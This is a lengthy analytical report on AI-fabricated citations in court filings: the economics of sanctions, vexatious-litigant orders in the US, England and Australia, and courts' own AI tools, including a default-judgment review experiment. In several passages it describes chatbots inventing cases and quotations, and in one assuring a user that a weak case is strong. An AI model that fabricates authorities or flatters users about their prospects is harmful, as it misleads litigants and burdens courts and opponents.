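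The fine followed the rates an Oregon appeals court had charged another lawyer: $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for an invented quotation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. At those rates, 15 cases and eight quotations come to $15,500, the amount of the fine. The remaining $94,704.38 was for the brothers' costs and legal fees, and the judge ordered the local lawyer to pay 15% of it for failing to take a meaningful part in the case, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). About six-sevenths of the total therefore depended on the opponents' spending rather than the number of fakes.

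The other heavy penalties of 2026 vary a lot in form. The two lawyers in *Whiting* had to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The sanctions did not depend on whether AI had written the briefs, and the judges did not expressly find that it had. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers only $2,500 each but suspended them from practicing before it for six months, which could easily cost them more than the fine. A Canadian lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, reportedly the highest such figure in the country, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

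Collecting the money can also be a problem. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who had already ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then had to issue another order for nearly $39,000 because the lawyer gave the people who uncovered the fakes "the runaround" when they tried to collect.

### Leniency toward people without lawyers

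Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, sued an Oklahoma school district without a lawyer and used AI to help write a motion that accused the district's lawyers of making false claims. The motion cited fictitious cases. The district asked for $7,000 to cover the time its lawyers had spent on the motion, and in March 2026 the magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Brownfield, who had already spent $1,800 on a certificate course about AI hallucinations, argued that courts should show more leniency to people without legal training, but he failed to overturn the fine.

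Bloomberg Law found that judges in more than a dozen other employment cases have warned or punished self-represented plaintiffs. The penalties can be larger than Brownfield's. A federal court in Mississippi ordered a man who had sued Amazon to pay what the company had spent responding to his invented citations. In June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* ruling, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint over fabricated cases and ordered the litigant to pay the opponent's legal fees.

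New York's state courts have been gentler. Their judges dealt with false citations in at least 13 cases over about a year, six of them involving self-represented litigants, and imposed no large fines on the non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). A lawyer in a New York foreclosure appeal received a $5,000 penalty for filing 23 fake citations. The lawyer admitted "a serious error" in a reply brief and then cited more fictitious cases in the same brief, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

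The argument for leniency is persuasive for a first mistake, because a person without legal training may not know that a chatbot can invent a case and often can't afford the databases lawyers use. It is less persuasive after a warning, particularly now that a free lookup tool exists. Leniency also costs the opponent money. If the school district's $7,000 estimate was right, Brownfield's fine would have covered about 7% of that amount.

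### What the threat is worth

A person deciding whether to check an AI-written brief can compare the cost of checking with:

**Expected penalty = chance of a sanction × size of the sanction**

Suppose an unchecked brief with 20 citations has a one in five chance of including an invented one, and the court or the opponent catches half of such briefs. The lawyer's chance of getting caught is then 10%. Vaquill counted 587 American decisions about lawyers, of which 158 (27%) carried a dollar penalty, with a median of $3,000. The expected fine is therefore 10% × 27% × $3,000, or $81.

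Checking all 20 citations at ten minutes each would take more than three hours, or $973 of work at the average lawyer's rate of $292 an hour. Fines alone would not make checking worthwhile unless the typical fine rose to about $36,000.

Lawyers also risk their licenses, which changes the result. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, or 20%. If such a sanction costs $60,000 in lost income, as a six-month suspension might for someone earning $120,000 a year, the expected loss is about $1,200, and checking is worth the cost. That estimate is probably too high, because many professional sanctions are milder than a suspension. But the median fine leaves out rare six-figure penalties, and a ruling like *Fletcher* can also hurt a lawyer's reputation with clients who search for their name.

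The table compares the lawyer with two self-represented litigants who face the same 10% risk. Each litigant is assumed to face a $500 court fine if sanctioned and to need ten hours for checking, valued at $20 an hour.

| | Lawyer | Litigant with savings | Litigant with no assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fine | $81 | $50 | $0, since the court can't collect |
| Expected loss from discipline | About $1,200 | None | None |
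| Cost of checking 20 citations | $973 | $200 | $200 |

Neither litigant has a financial reason to check citations. A court can still penalize someone with no assets by dismissing their case. In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition over invented citations, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

Dismissal, however, deters people with strong claims more than people with weak ones. A 60% chance of winning $10,000 is worth $6,000, so a 10% risk of losing the claim to a sanction costs $600. For someone with a 1% chance of winning, the same risk costs $10. Dismissal therefore does little to stop a person who keeps filing hopeless claims, and the court's remaining option is usually to ban that person from filing more.

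Sanctions can't deter people from making a mistake they don't know is possible. Ignorance of the danger is becoming a weaker excuse for lawyers, and Elrod wrote that it is "certainly no longer" one.

Checking a whole brief with an automated lookup costs the lawyer about $49 if it takes ten minutes, which is less than the $81 expected fine. Even today's modest fines should therefore give a lawyer a financial reason to confirm that the cited cases exist, but not to read them all.

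### Whether sanctions are failing

In February 2026 Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", and the figures at the time supported this. According to Vaquill, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. The increase suggests that sanctions may not be working.

But the number of decisions depends on several things at once:

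**Decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share that courts catch and write about**

If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold and sanctions halved the share with invented citations, decisions about such citations would still rise fivefold. Judges have also learned what to look for since *Mata*, so they catch a larger share of them. The rise through 2025 is therefore compatible with sanctions having worked quite well.

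The worldwide count has since stopped rising. It was 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, according to Robert. Charlotin attributes the change mostly to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline may come from delay in finding decisions. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reported 719 cases in the database in January 2026. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, the database now holds 944 decisions from before 2026, so about 225 of them, nearly a quarter, were added later. A similar delay could explain the whole drop between the first quarter and the third. The safer conclusion is that the steep growth of 2025 is over. Because AI use kept spreading in 2026, the number of decisions per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen.

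Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants tests sanctions better than the total number of cases does. Both groups use chatbots, but courts have imposed the heavy penalties mainly on lawyers. If those penalties had made lawyers much more careful, their share of the cases should have dropped. The lawyers' share was 42% in Pfefferkorn's October 2025 download (114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented litigants) and 39% among the entries added over the following year.

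That is hardly any change. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people that year, or judges may have become quicker to write about lawyers' mistakes, and either would hide a deterrent effect. Still, there is little sign that the six-figure penalties made lawyers more careful relative to people who risk a $500 fine. Better models would explain more simply why the growth ended, because they would help both groups about equally.

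### When the citations are real

As models improve, invented cases should become rarer, but mistakes about real cases are harder to find. Elrod noted that false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases had become common, and Calvert (2026) also says in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that they are difficult to discover. One lawyer, who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees on AI, learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that his correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

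An often-quoted error rate for legal research tools is 17% to 33%, from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites. The tools have changed since then, so those figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Newer evidence describes the kinds of mistakes more than how often they occur. According to Hicks, the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs in 2026 and found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A tool that only checks whether cited cases exist would miss these errors. Catching them takes a legal database that tracks whether a ruling still stands, or a lawyer who knows the case.

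Lawyers also have less reason to check citations as models improve. If the chance of an invented citation fell from one in five to one in fifty, the lawyer's expected penalty would fall from about $1,280 to $128, well below the $973 cost of a careful read. The remaining mistakes would then be more likely to reach the court.

A brief can also cite every case accurately and still waste everyone's time. Sanctions do little about such briefs, because Rule 11 penalizes frivolous arguments, not ones that merely lose. In *Fletcher*, the trial judge's penalties of about $33,000 for bringing a bad lawsuit did not survive the first appeal, since judging whether a lawyer investigated properly requires evidence and a fair hearing. The $2,500 penalty for false quotations rested on facts that anyone could confirm by opening the cited cases. An invented citation is unusually easy to prove, and a litigant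 who switches to a better model deprives the court of that proof without having a better case.

In September 2026 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal found a family lawyer's motion frivolous, late and legally insufficient. The judges called it "AI slop" and warned that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings", as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*. They said they might refer the lawyer, who denied using AI for court filings, to the state bar for discipline. The court's objections to the motion would apply whoever or whatever wrote it, but it could threaten bar discipline only because the author was a licensed lawyer.

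English costs orders handle accurate but weak cases better than sanctions do, because the winner doesn't have to prove misconduct. Like a refundable fee, they make people with weaker cases pay more on average. They also compensate the opponent for some of the work of responding.

Costs orders still deter some good claims. If the loser must pay £10,000 towards the winner's costs, a person with a 60% chance of winning £5,000 can expect on average to gain £3,000 from the claim but lose £4,000 in costs, so they're better off not suing. For that reason, the loser in an English small claims case or employment tribunal ordinarily doesn't have to pay for the winner's lawyers, and many people represent themselves in both. A claimant without money or assets can ignore the threat of a costs order, just as they can ignore a fine.

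## Orders restricting vexatious litigants

A fine doesn't deter a person who can't pay it, but a court can still refuse to accept that person's next filing. England passed the first law allowing this in 1896, largely in response to Alexander Chaffers, a solicitor who kept suing prominent Victorians and didn't pay the costs when he lost. Vexatious-litigant orders work well against a few very prolific people, but they can't do much about the recent growth in filings because most AI-flagged complaints seem to come from people with no record of abuse.

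### Seventy-one lawsuits in Alaska

A woman named Lewis, who had no lawyer, filed 71 lawsuits in Alaska's federal court within a year. Many accused the Air Force, and some of her filings said that it and others were harassing her with stolen military technology. On August 28, 2026, Judge Sharon Gleason moved to restrict her, according to Alaska News' *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits* (2026). Appeals court rulings require a federal judge to do four things before making such an order:

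1. **Give notice and a chance to object.** Gleason gave Lewis 30 days to explain why the court should not declare her vexatious.
2. **List the filings behind the decision.** Lewis had filed 63 lawsuits between September 9 and November 14, 2025, then eight more in 2026. In under four weeks that summer she also filed more than 60 motions to reopen closed cases.
3. **Find that the filings are frivolous or harassing.** Gleason found that they were both, partly because Lewis kept suing people and agencies that the law protects from such suits. She had named the Air Force in more than 45 cases.
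4. **Keep the restriction narrow.** The proposed order covers only the federal court in Alaska, where the court would check each new case, motion or document before accepting it.

By then, another judge, Ralph Beistline, had received all of the first 63 cases and dismissed 60 of them at screening. Lewis then sued him for dismissing them. The proposed order would not stop her from suing in Alaska's state courts, where she has also filed numerous cases against many of the same defendants.

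### California's count and England's ladder

Under California's 1963 statute, a court can declare a self-represented litigant vexatious if they have lost at least five cases in the previous seven years, not counting small claims. A case also counts toward the five if it has been pending for two years without a trial or hearing and the delay is unjustified.

A court can also act against someone who hasn't lost five cases if they keep relitigating a decided dispute, repeatedly file meritless motions, or have been declared vexatious by another court on similar facts. The threshold for motions is high, and most decisions that appeals courts have upheld on this ground involved dozens of them. Defendants can also qualify as vexatious, as the Daily Journal's *How frivolous filings drain public resources* explains.

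The court can then require security, which is money set aside to cover the opponent's costs. It can also make a prefiling order, at a party's request or on its own initiative, under the code section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 391.7* (2026). The standard form, the Judicial Council of California's *Prefiling Order*, bars the person from starting a case in any California state court without the presiding judge's approval, unless a lawyer represents them. Under *Holcomb v. U.S. Bank National Ass'n* (2005), the judge can approve a case only if it appears to have merit and is not meant to harass or delay.

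In family and probate cases, the order covers most motions as well as new lawsuits, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*. In other civil cases it covers only new lawsuits, so it doesn't stop someone from filing many motions in a case that is already open.

England and Wales have three levels of civil restraint order, which all depend on earlier rulings that a claim or application was "totally without merit", meaning bound to fail. A judge can make a limited order after two such applications in the same case. People who persist can face an extended order, which covers related disputes, or a general order, which covers everything they file in the named courts. In the worst cases, the Attorney General can ask the High Court for a separate order that covers every civil court.

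| Order | What leads to it | What it stops without permission | Who decides on permission | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Frivolous or harassing filings, with no fixed number | Whatever the order names, in that court | That court | Usually no end date |
| California prefiling order | Most simply, five losses in seven years | New self-represented cases in all the state's courts | The presiding judge, or another judge acting for them | Until a court lifts it |
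| English limited order | Two applications totally without merit in one case | More applications in that case | A judge | The rest of the case |
| English extended order | Persistently vexatious behavior | Filings about the same matters | A judge | Up to three years |
| English general order | Persistence that an extended order would not stop | All filings in the High Court or named county courts | A judge | Up to three years |

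A Californian who wants an order lifted has to apply to the court that made it, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Otherwise the order can last for many years. The Judicial Council of California's *Vexatious Litigant List* (2024) still includes orders from 2003 and 2008.

### Why judges keep them narrow

Someone who has filed dozens of hopeless lawsuits can still have a good claim later. Suppose the man with the wrong debt on his credit report sues the bureau six times and loses every case. The next year his landlord illegally locks him out. A federal order limited to suits against the bureau wouldn't affect a claim against the landlord, but a California prefiling order would require him to get a judge's permission to sue while he was still locked out of his home.

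Courts usually answer that requiring permission to file preserves the right to sue. A California appeals court held in *Bravo v. Ismaj* (2002) that a vexatious litigant doesn't lose access to the courts, according to the legal research site Trellis. Gleason likewise wrote that her restriction "will not block Plaintiff's access to the judicial system". This is true only if someone reads the requests for permission fairly, and a judge who has already dismissed 60 cases from the same person may not expect much from the next one.

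The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Alaska, has struck down orders that went too far. According to the National Law Review, these included a ban on filing any lawsuit and a requirement that a court approve every future filing as "meritorious". California's statute makes permission to file depend on merit, so state judges can reject weak cases that a federal court might have to accept.

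A July 2026 order against Vivek Shah (not the researcher of the same surname) shows how narrow a federal order can be. It applies only to new digital-privacy suits in one federal district, and the case in which the judge issued it continued as normal. Shah had filed at least 29 lawsuits since 2021, many of them under California's privacy law. The court found that he sought out violations on companies' websites, ran enough searches to reach the sum required for federal jurisdiction, and dropped the case when a company fought back. According to the law firm Glaser Weil's *Serial CIPA Plaintiff Vivek Shah Declared Vexatious Litigant*, he had never litigated a claim to the merits. The judge took this as a sign that he wanted to pressure companies into settling.

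Shah's motives mattered to that decision, but an order doesn't always require bad motives. A federal judge can rely on frivolousness alone, the English test is only whether an application was bound to fail, and under Queensland's statute a proceeding without merit can be vexatious whatever the reason for it. A court can therefore restrict even a person who sincerely believes a chatbot's repeated assurances that their case is strong.

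### How many people are under an order

Outside California, courts restrict very few litigants. Scotland's published list had 13 names in December 2024. The Australian state of Victoria declared 21 people vexatious between 1930 and June 2019, or about one every four years. The number in South Australia rose from two in 2005 to seven in 2019.

The Federal Court of Australia's register of vexatious litigants had at least 49 names by June 2019, after 43 years, or roughly one new name a year. Self-represented proceedings in the court have since risen by 384. If the court still makes orders at about that rate, they can't have much effect on that growth.

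California's list has several thousand names, from orders going back to 1991. Even 3,000 names would mean about 90 a year, and roughly 30 times as many per resident as in Scotland. There are fewer people than entries because courts list name variants separately, and one construction company takes up four rows. But California clearly uses these orders far more than Scotland, probably because any judge can make one without waiting for a request and the five-loss test is easy to apply.

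The Australian figures show how rare these orders were when courts last had an ordinary number of filings. They predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether judges have begun to make orders faster. If people filing 20 lawsuits a year had brought all 18,280 of the extra self-represented cases in American federal courts in fiscal 2025, courts would have needed about 900 new orders to stop them. That would be about ten times California's annual rate, and very few people file 20 lawsuits a year.

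### Most of the new filers have no record

An order can't stop a person's first lawsuit. Cohen-Sasson therefore checked whether each plaintiff's name had appeared earlier in the study's sample of civil rights and other statutory complaints, which begins in fiscal 2018. Among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release and written without a court form, the name was new in 79.4% of the AI-flagged ones and 70.2% of the rest. The difference is too large to be explained by chance.

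About 794 of every 1,000 AI-flagged complaints came from names not seen before. If courts had restricted everyone after a single complaint, which no court would do, they could have stopped at most the other 206. An order that required five earlier cases would have stopped far fewer.

The true share of first-time filers is likely to be below 79.4%. "New" means new to the sample, which leaves out state courts, other types of case, and any complaint that nobody had uploaded to the public archive. A person with ten state lawsuits would count as a first-time filer. So would someone who changed the form of their name, as Lewis did after filing her first 63 cases under a hyphenated version. Common names cause the opposite mistake, because two people called Maria Garcia look like one repeat filer, but the missing cases probably matter more.

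The gap between the two groups is more reliable than either percentage, since the same omissions affect both. AI-flagged complaints are mostly recent, so the people who filed them had more years in which to have appeared earlier, yet fewer of them had. But some of the gap may come from serial litigants reusing their old complaints, as they often do, because a complaint first written in 2019 won't read like AI text.

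Shah and Levy reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Their preliminary analysis found that existing filers were suing more often, but that this effect was small compared with the arrival of new filers. They had only last names to work with and left the analysis out of their paper, so it deserves limited weight. Matching on last names merges unrelated people, which should, if anything, make repeat filing look more common than it is, so a small effect is easier to believe than a large one would have been.

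Both findings are about new lawsuits, but much of the extra work comes from papers filed within a case. Self-represented cases now average 6.4 more early docket entries than before AI. If 5% of cases produced the whole increase, those cases would average 128 extra entries each, and orders limited to them could remove most of the growth. If the increase were spread evenly, no judge would restrict anyone for filing six or seven more entries. Shah and Levy report only averages, which don't show how the increase is distributed.

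### Florida's rule that a lawyer must sign

Orders restricting vexatious litigants suit people like Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred Florida lawyer with a fraud conviction. Starting in April 2025, he filed more than 70 documents in a trial court, many reportedly generated with AI. Hill (2026) reported in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal told the clerk on November 18, 2026, to reject anything further from him unless a lawyer in good standing had signed it. The judges wrote that abusive AI filing "poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice".

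Jones had enough legal training to keep a case going. He had already lost his license, so professional discipline could no longer deter him, and a filing restriction was one of the few tools left.

Jones's pace of 70 documents in about 19 months was not remarkable, however. That is fewer than four a month, which a determined person could manage without AI. Lewis, whom Alaska News does not describe as using AI, filed 63 lawsuits in less than ten weeks. AI may have made Jones's documents longer or harder to dismiss, but the number alone doesn't show what the technology added. His case also shows how long a court may tolerate a litigant before it acts.

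Florida courts issued orders against vexatious litigants before AI filings became a common complaint. In *Order Restricting Appellant, Teresa M. Gaffney, from Future Pro Se Filings* (2024), a Florida District Court of Appeal restricted Gaffney's future pro se filings after she had started fifteen proceedings there over two county cases. The court first had to give her notice and a chance to respond, which the state's supreme court has required since at least 1999.

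The orders also apply only in the court that issues them. In September 2025, an appeals court barred a litigant named Arce from filing there without a lawyer about his family case. In December it barred him from filing anything there without a lawyer. He had meanwhile gone to the Florida Supreme Court, which had to follow its own notice procedure in 2026 before it could sanction him.

Requiring a lawyer's signature saves more court time than requiring the court's permission, because a clerk can check a signature in seconds and no judge has to read the document. It shifts screening to lawyers, who have their own licenses to protect. But the litigant may not find a lawyer, since few would take on a $1,500 claim for someone a court has just called abusive, even if the claim was good. For a poor litigant, the rule can be close to a complete ban.

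Some Florida judges may now be willing to consider an order on a shorter record. *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals panel told a self-represented woman to explain why it should not bar her from filing without a lawyer. The panel had found her brief full of "nonsense" arguments and "legal double talk", which it associated with AI. If the brief was the main reason, that is a much lower threshold than fifteen proceedings. Courts could then restrict many more AI users, including people on their first case, but they would be doing so because of the quality of one document. The usual justification for these orders, that the person has had many chances and ignored every explanation, wouldn't apply.

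### Less attention for each filing

A Canadian judge has suggested a response that doesn't depend on a litigant's record. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in the civil case of a self-represented man who said he had relied on AI to prepare his submissions. She wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who rely on AI for irrelevant submissions, and won't always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that her ruling didn't point to any particular AI error in his papers.

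Griffin was worried about a general trend toward overlong, more aggressive submissions that used legal-sounding language with no connection to legal principles. She suspected that AI had written at least some of them. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that judges and tribunal members elsewhere in Canada had similar complaints. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, pointed out that the province already had too few judges to hear each day's applications, for reasons that go well beyond AI.

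Mach does not report any restriction on the man's future filings. Griffin proposed spending less time on each bad argument. That would help with first-time filers, whom a vexatious-litigant order can't reach, and it needs no notice period or findings about a person's past.

If judges stop explaining why arguments fail, later orders could also be harder to justify, because a litigant can more plausibly say that nobody ever told them. Gleason relied partly on the fact that her court had repeatedly told Lewis why her claims could not go forward. In England, a restraint order depends on earlier rulings that applications were totally without merit. One sentence of explanation, or a standard paragraph for common mistakes, would probably protect the record without taking much of a judge's time.

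### How much an AI agent could file first

The notice period is necessary for fairness, but the person can keep filing while it runs. The total that arrives before an order takes effect is:

**Filings before an order = filings before the court acts + (filings per week × weeks until the order)**

Suppose a court decides to act after a person's tenth lawsuit and then takes 60 days, with 30 for the person's response and 30 for writing the notice and the ruling. The table compares four people. An AI agent here is a program that can write the text and also fill in and submit the forms. The figure of 20 complaints a day is an assumption.

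| How the person works | Lawsuits per week | Lawsuits before the order | Fees at $411 each, without waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 40 hours each | 1 | 19 | About $7,800 |
| At Lewis's pace in fall 2025 | 6.6 | 66 | About $27,000 |
| With a chatbot, two hours each, full time | 20 | 181 | About $74,000 |
| With an AI agent, 20 a day | 140 | 1,210 | About $497,000 |

This would be very quick for a court, since Gleason's proposal came nearly a year after Lewis's first lawsuit. The delay hardly matters when a litigant works by hand, because it adds only nine cases, but a litigant with an agent files nearly all their lawsuits after the court has decided that there is a problem.

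The last column shows that the filing fee would stop almost anybody from doing this. The danger comes from people with fee waivers, which Lewis requested in her four most recent cases. A court can respond by refusing to treat a case as filed until it has ruled on the waiver request, although somebody still has to process each request.

Motions are a bigger gap, because they are free once a case is open. A person who had paid $411 once could have an agent file the same 1,200 documents as motions. Something similar may already be happening on a smaller scale. A defense lawyer named Vu said of disputes with AI-assisted litigants, "We were getting responses to our filings within an hour" (Bloomberg Government, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

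The three systems would handle such a person differently. England's limited order best suits rapid motions, since a judge can make it after two hopeless applications in a case. California's five-loss test is the slowest, because someone who filed 500 lawsuits last week has not yet lost any of them. The court would have to rely on the rule about meritless motions or wait for cases to finish. The federal test has no minimum number, so a judge could give notice after a week of extreme filing, but would still have to show from the filings themselves that they were frivolous or harassing.

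Courts could reduce the damage without shortening the notice period. Sending all of a person's cases to one judge, as Alaska did at first, lets that judge reuse reasoning. A court could also log new filings during those 60 days but not act on them until it had decided whether to make the order. It would need an exception for emergencies, and it would have to count each document as filed on the day it arrived. Otherwise, people could miss legal deadlines even if the court never made the order.

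Neither step helps if the person goes to another court. An order in Alaska has no effect in the other 93 federal districts, and an agent can change the court's name on a complaint in seconds. California avoids this problem among its own courts by sending clerks a statewide list. But a clerk searching the list still has to recognize the name, and Lewis's hyphen or a slightly different company name can prevent that.

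### Whether permission becomes a new queue

Once an order is in place, each request for permission still needs a decision. In the earlier example, a hopeless case took 11.5 hours of staff time if it ran its course, so a person who filed 15 of them used about 173 hours. If a judge can check each request in one hour, 15 requests take 15 hours, and the order saves about 158 hours a year, compared with the 20 hours we assume it takes to prepare. Defendants gain even more, because they don't have to respond to a case that never gets permission.

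The saving disappears if the person sends 173 requests. Writing that many complaints by hand, at 40 hours each, would take over three years of full-time work, so courts used to have little reason to worry about it. With a chatbot it would take about nine weeks, and with an agent filing 20 a day it would take nine days. If the requests are long and polished enough to take three hours each to review, 58 would eliminate the saving.

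Asking for permission to file a lawsuit may even cost less than filing one. If the court reviews the request before collecting the filing fee, a person under an order can submit any number of requests for free, even if they would otherwise have owed $411 each time.

Lewis's proposed order has this weakness because it covers every motion and document as well as every new case. The court could at least reject such papers without a full ruling, and the defendants wouldn't see them.

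In England, a person who keeps making hopeless applications can lose the right to appeal refusals, and New Zealand allows no appeal when a judge refuses permission. These rules stop one refusal from leading to several more documents, but they don't limit the number of first requests. Florida's signature rule does limit first requests, but it also shuts out people who can't find a lawyer.

A cap on requests would probably be fairer. Suppose a court allowed a restricted person only one open request at a time, of at most five pages, and took a week to decide each one. The person could then send at most 52 requests a year, which would take the court about 52 hours at one hour each, however fast the AI wrote. Someone with a good claim would usually wait a week or two. A person facing eviction can't wait that long, so the court would need a separate route for emergencies and would have to decide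 quickly whether each supposed emergency was real.

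## Sorting cases and using AI inside the courts

Courts can spend less time on filings they can't keep out. They have long done this through triage, sending simple cases to shorter procedures and routine work to people other than judges. Many now also use AI to read, check and draft documents. In the best experiment so far, an AI assistant cut the time for one kind of review by about a quarter. That saving would help, but it is much smaller than the growth in self-represented litigation.

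### Triage without AI

A federal plaintiff picks a code for the type of case on a cover sheet, and the type often determines the procedure. In a Social Security appeal, for instance, the judge normally rules on the agency's record and each side's brief, without hearing witnesses.

Courts can also assign the work to magistrate judges or staff attorneys, which saves a district judge's time unless a plaintiff's specific objections require the judge to review the matter afresh.

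Standard forms save reading time because they put the facts in predictable places. Suppose the man with the wrong debt on his credit report had a form with boxes for the date he complained, the bureau's reply and the loan he lost. A staff attorney could probably see in a couple of minutes whether he had a claim. A box for a date also leaves little room for the legal argument that a chatbot can use to pad a blank page. But federal courts generally let people outside prison write their own complaints without using a form.

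Staff at self-help desks explain forms and deadlines to people before a judge sees their case, but they can't give legal advice. Stanford University (2026) reported that tenants facing eviction in Los Angeles struggle to understand court notices and find reliable help, and that court staff often lack a clear system for directing them to it. More than half of the tenants in the county's 2023 eviction cases never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment. Stanford Law School is working with the court on an AI tool that would ask people about their problem and refer them to suitable help. If it works, more tenants will answer, which would be a good result but would give the court more contested cases to decide.

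Separate tracks for small claims probably do the most to contain AI-written paperwork. In a California small claims court, an individual can sue for up to $12,500 by filling in a form. Lawyers ordinarily can't appear for either side, and the judge hears both people in person, often for only a few minutes. The parties file few written motions, so a chatbot has little to write. England sends most money claims of up to £10,000 to a similar track. Federal district courts have no small claims track, so the man's $1,500 claim against the credit bureau follows much the same rules as a claim for $15 million.

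### What AI tools do for courts

Some of the most useful tools do clerical work. People without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in the federal Ninth Circuit last year. Their papers are often handwritten, and the court uses AI to turn them into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against their filing rules, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. These tools save clerks time but don't help anyone decide whether an appeal has merit.

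Trial judges have mostly found their own uses for AI. Yvonne Campos, a state judge in San Diego who can have as many as 130 cases in a day, surveyed the court's 135 judges about AI. Some said they used Claude to check the arithmetic in child support orders, according to Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026). Others used Gemini or ChatGPT for quick research because a specialist legal tool took ten minutes to answer. Only 10% to 12% of the judges replied, so these habits may not be typical. Several respondents had tried AI but stopped using it after getting inaccurate information, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

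Some federal judges use AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly (Ho and Martin, *An AI Playground for the Courts*, 2026).

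The surveyed judges were more likely to use AI products from legal publishers than general models such as Claude, but Ho and Martin found that the legal products often do worse. When they tested a Westlaw tool on finding every federal crime in the U.S. Code, it found fewer than half as many provisions as a general Google tool did, and it also invented 121 provisions.

Research tools can also do work that a judge's staff would rarely have time for. Justice Stephen Breyer's 2010 dissent included a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads had a certain protection from being fired. STARA, a system built by Ho's lab at Stanford, recovered 93% of the list in under an hour and found at least eight plausible entries that Breyer had missed.

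The Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, is testing a tool that goes further. The court began its partnership with the startup Learned Hand in February and announced the pilot on March 18, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026), the tool summarizes cases, does research, helps with drafting and links everything it writes to the case file. Six civil judges are taking part, according to Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, a digest of press coverage. The tool can use samples of a judge's writing to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often give the parties before a hearing. The judges must review and edit every draft.

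The court doesn't seem to have published any results, so it isn't clear whether the tool still saves time when a judge has to check its output. A judge may also be more likely to accept a draft without much thought if it is written in the judge's own style.

### A test on default judgments

The best evidence comes from a different project at the same court. When a company that buys old debts sues someone who doesn't respond, it can ask for a default judgment. California law requires the company to document the debt first. Staff at the Los Angeles court review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, spending about four minutes on each to check over a dozen requirements.

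In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had a defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, that should have blocked the judgment. In 10%, the company asked for more than the complaint allowed, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. A case could have more than one problem. The court had approved all 92 requests in the audit's random sample, although six had a blocking defect.

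The researchers then built an assistant to help with the review. It works in five steps:

1. Software converts the case file, about 55 pages on average, into text.
2. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to matter.
3. An AI model picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
4. The software looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find.
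5. The model uses what is left to mark the requirement as satisfied or not, with an explanation that links to the source.

The fourth step keeps the model from relying on an invented quotation. The model can still misread a real one, so a person makes the final decision.

The researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers compared the students' decisions with the majority view of three trained research assistants, who each reviewed every case.

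| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and not too old to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
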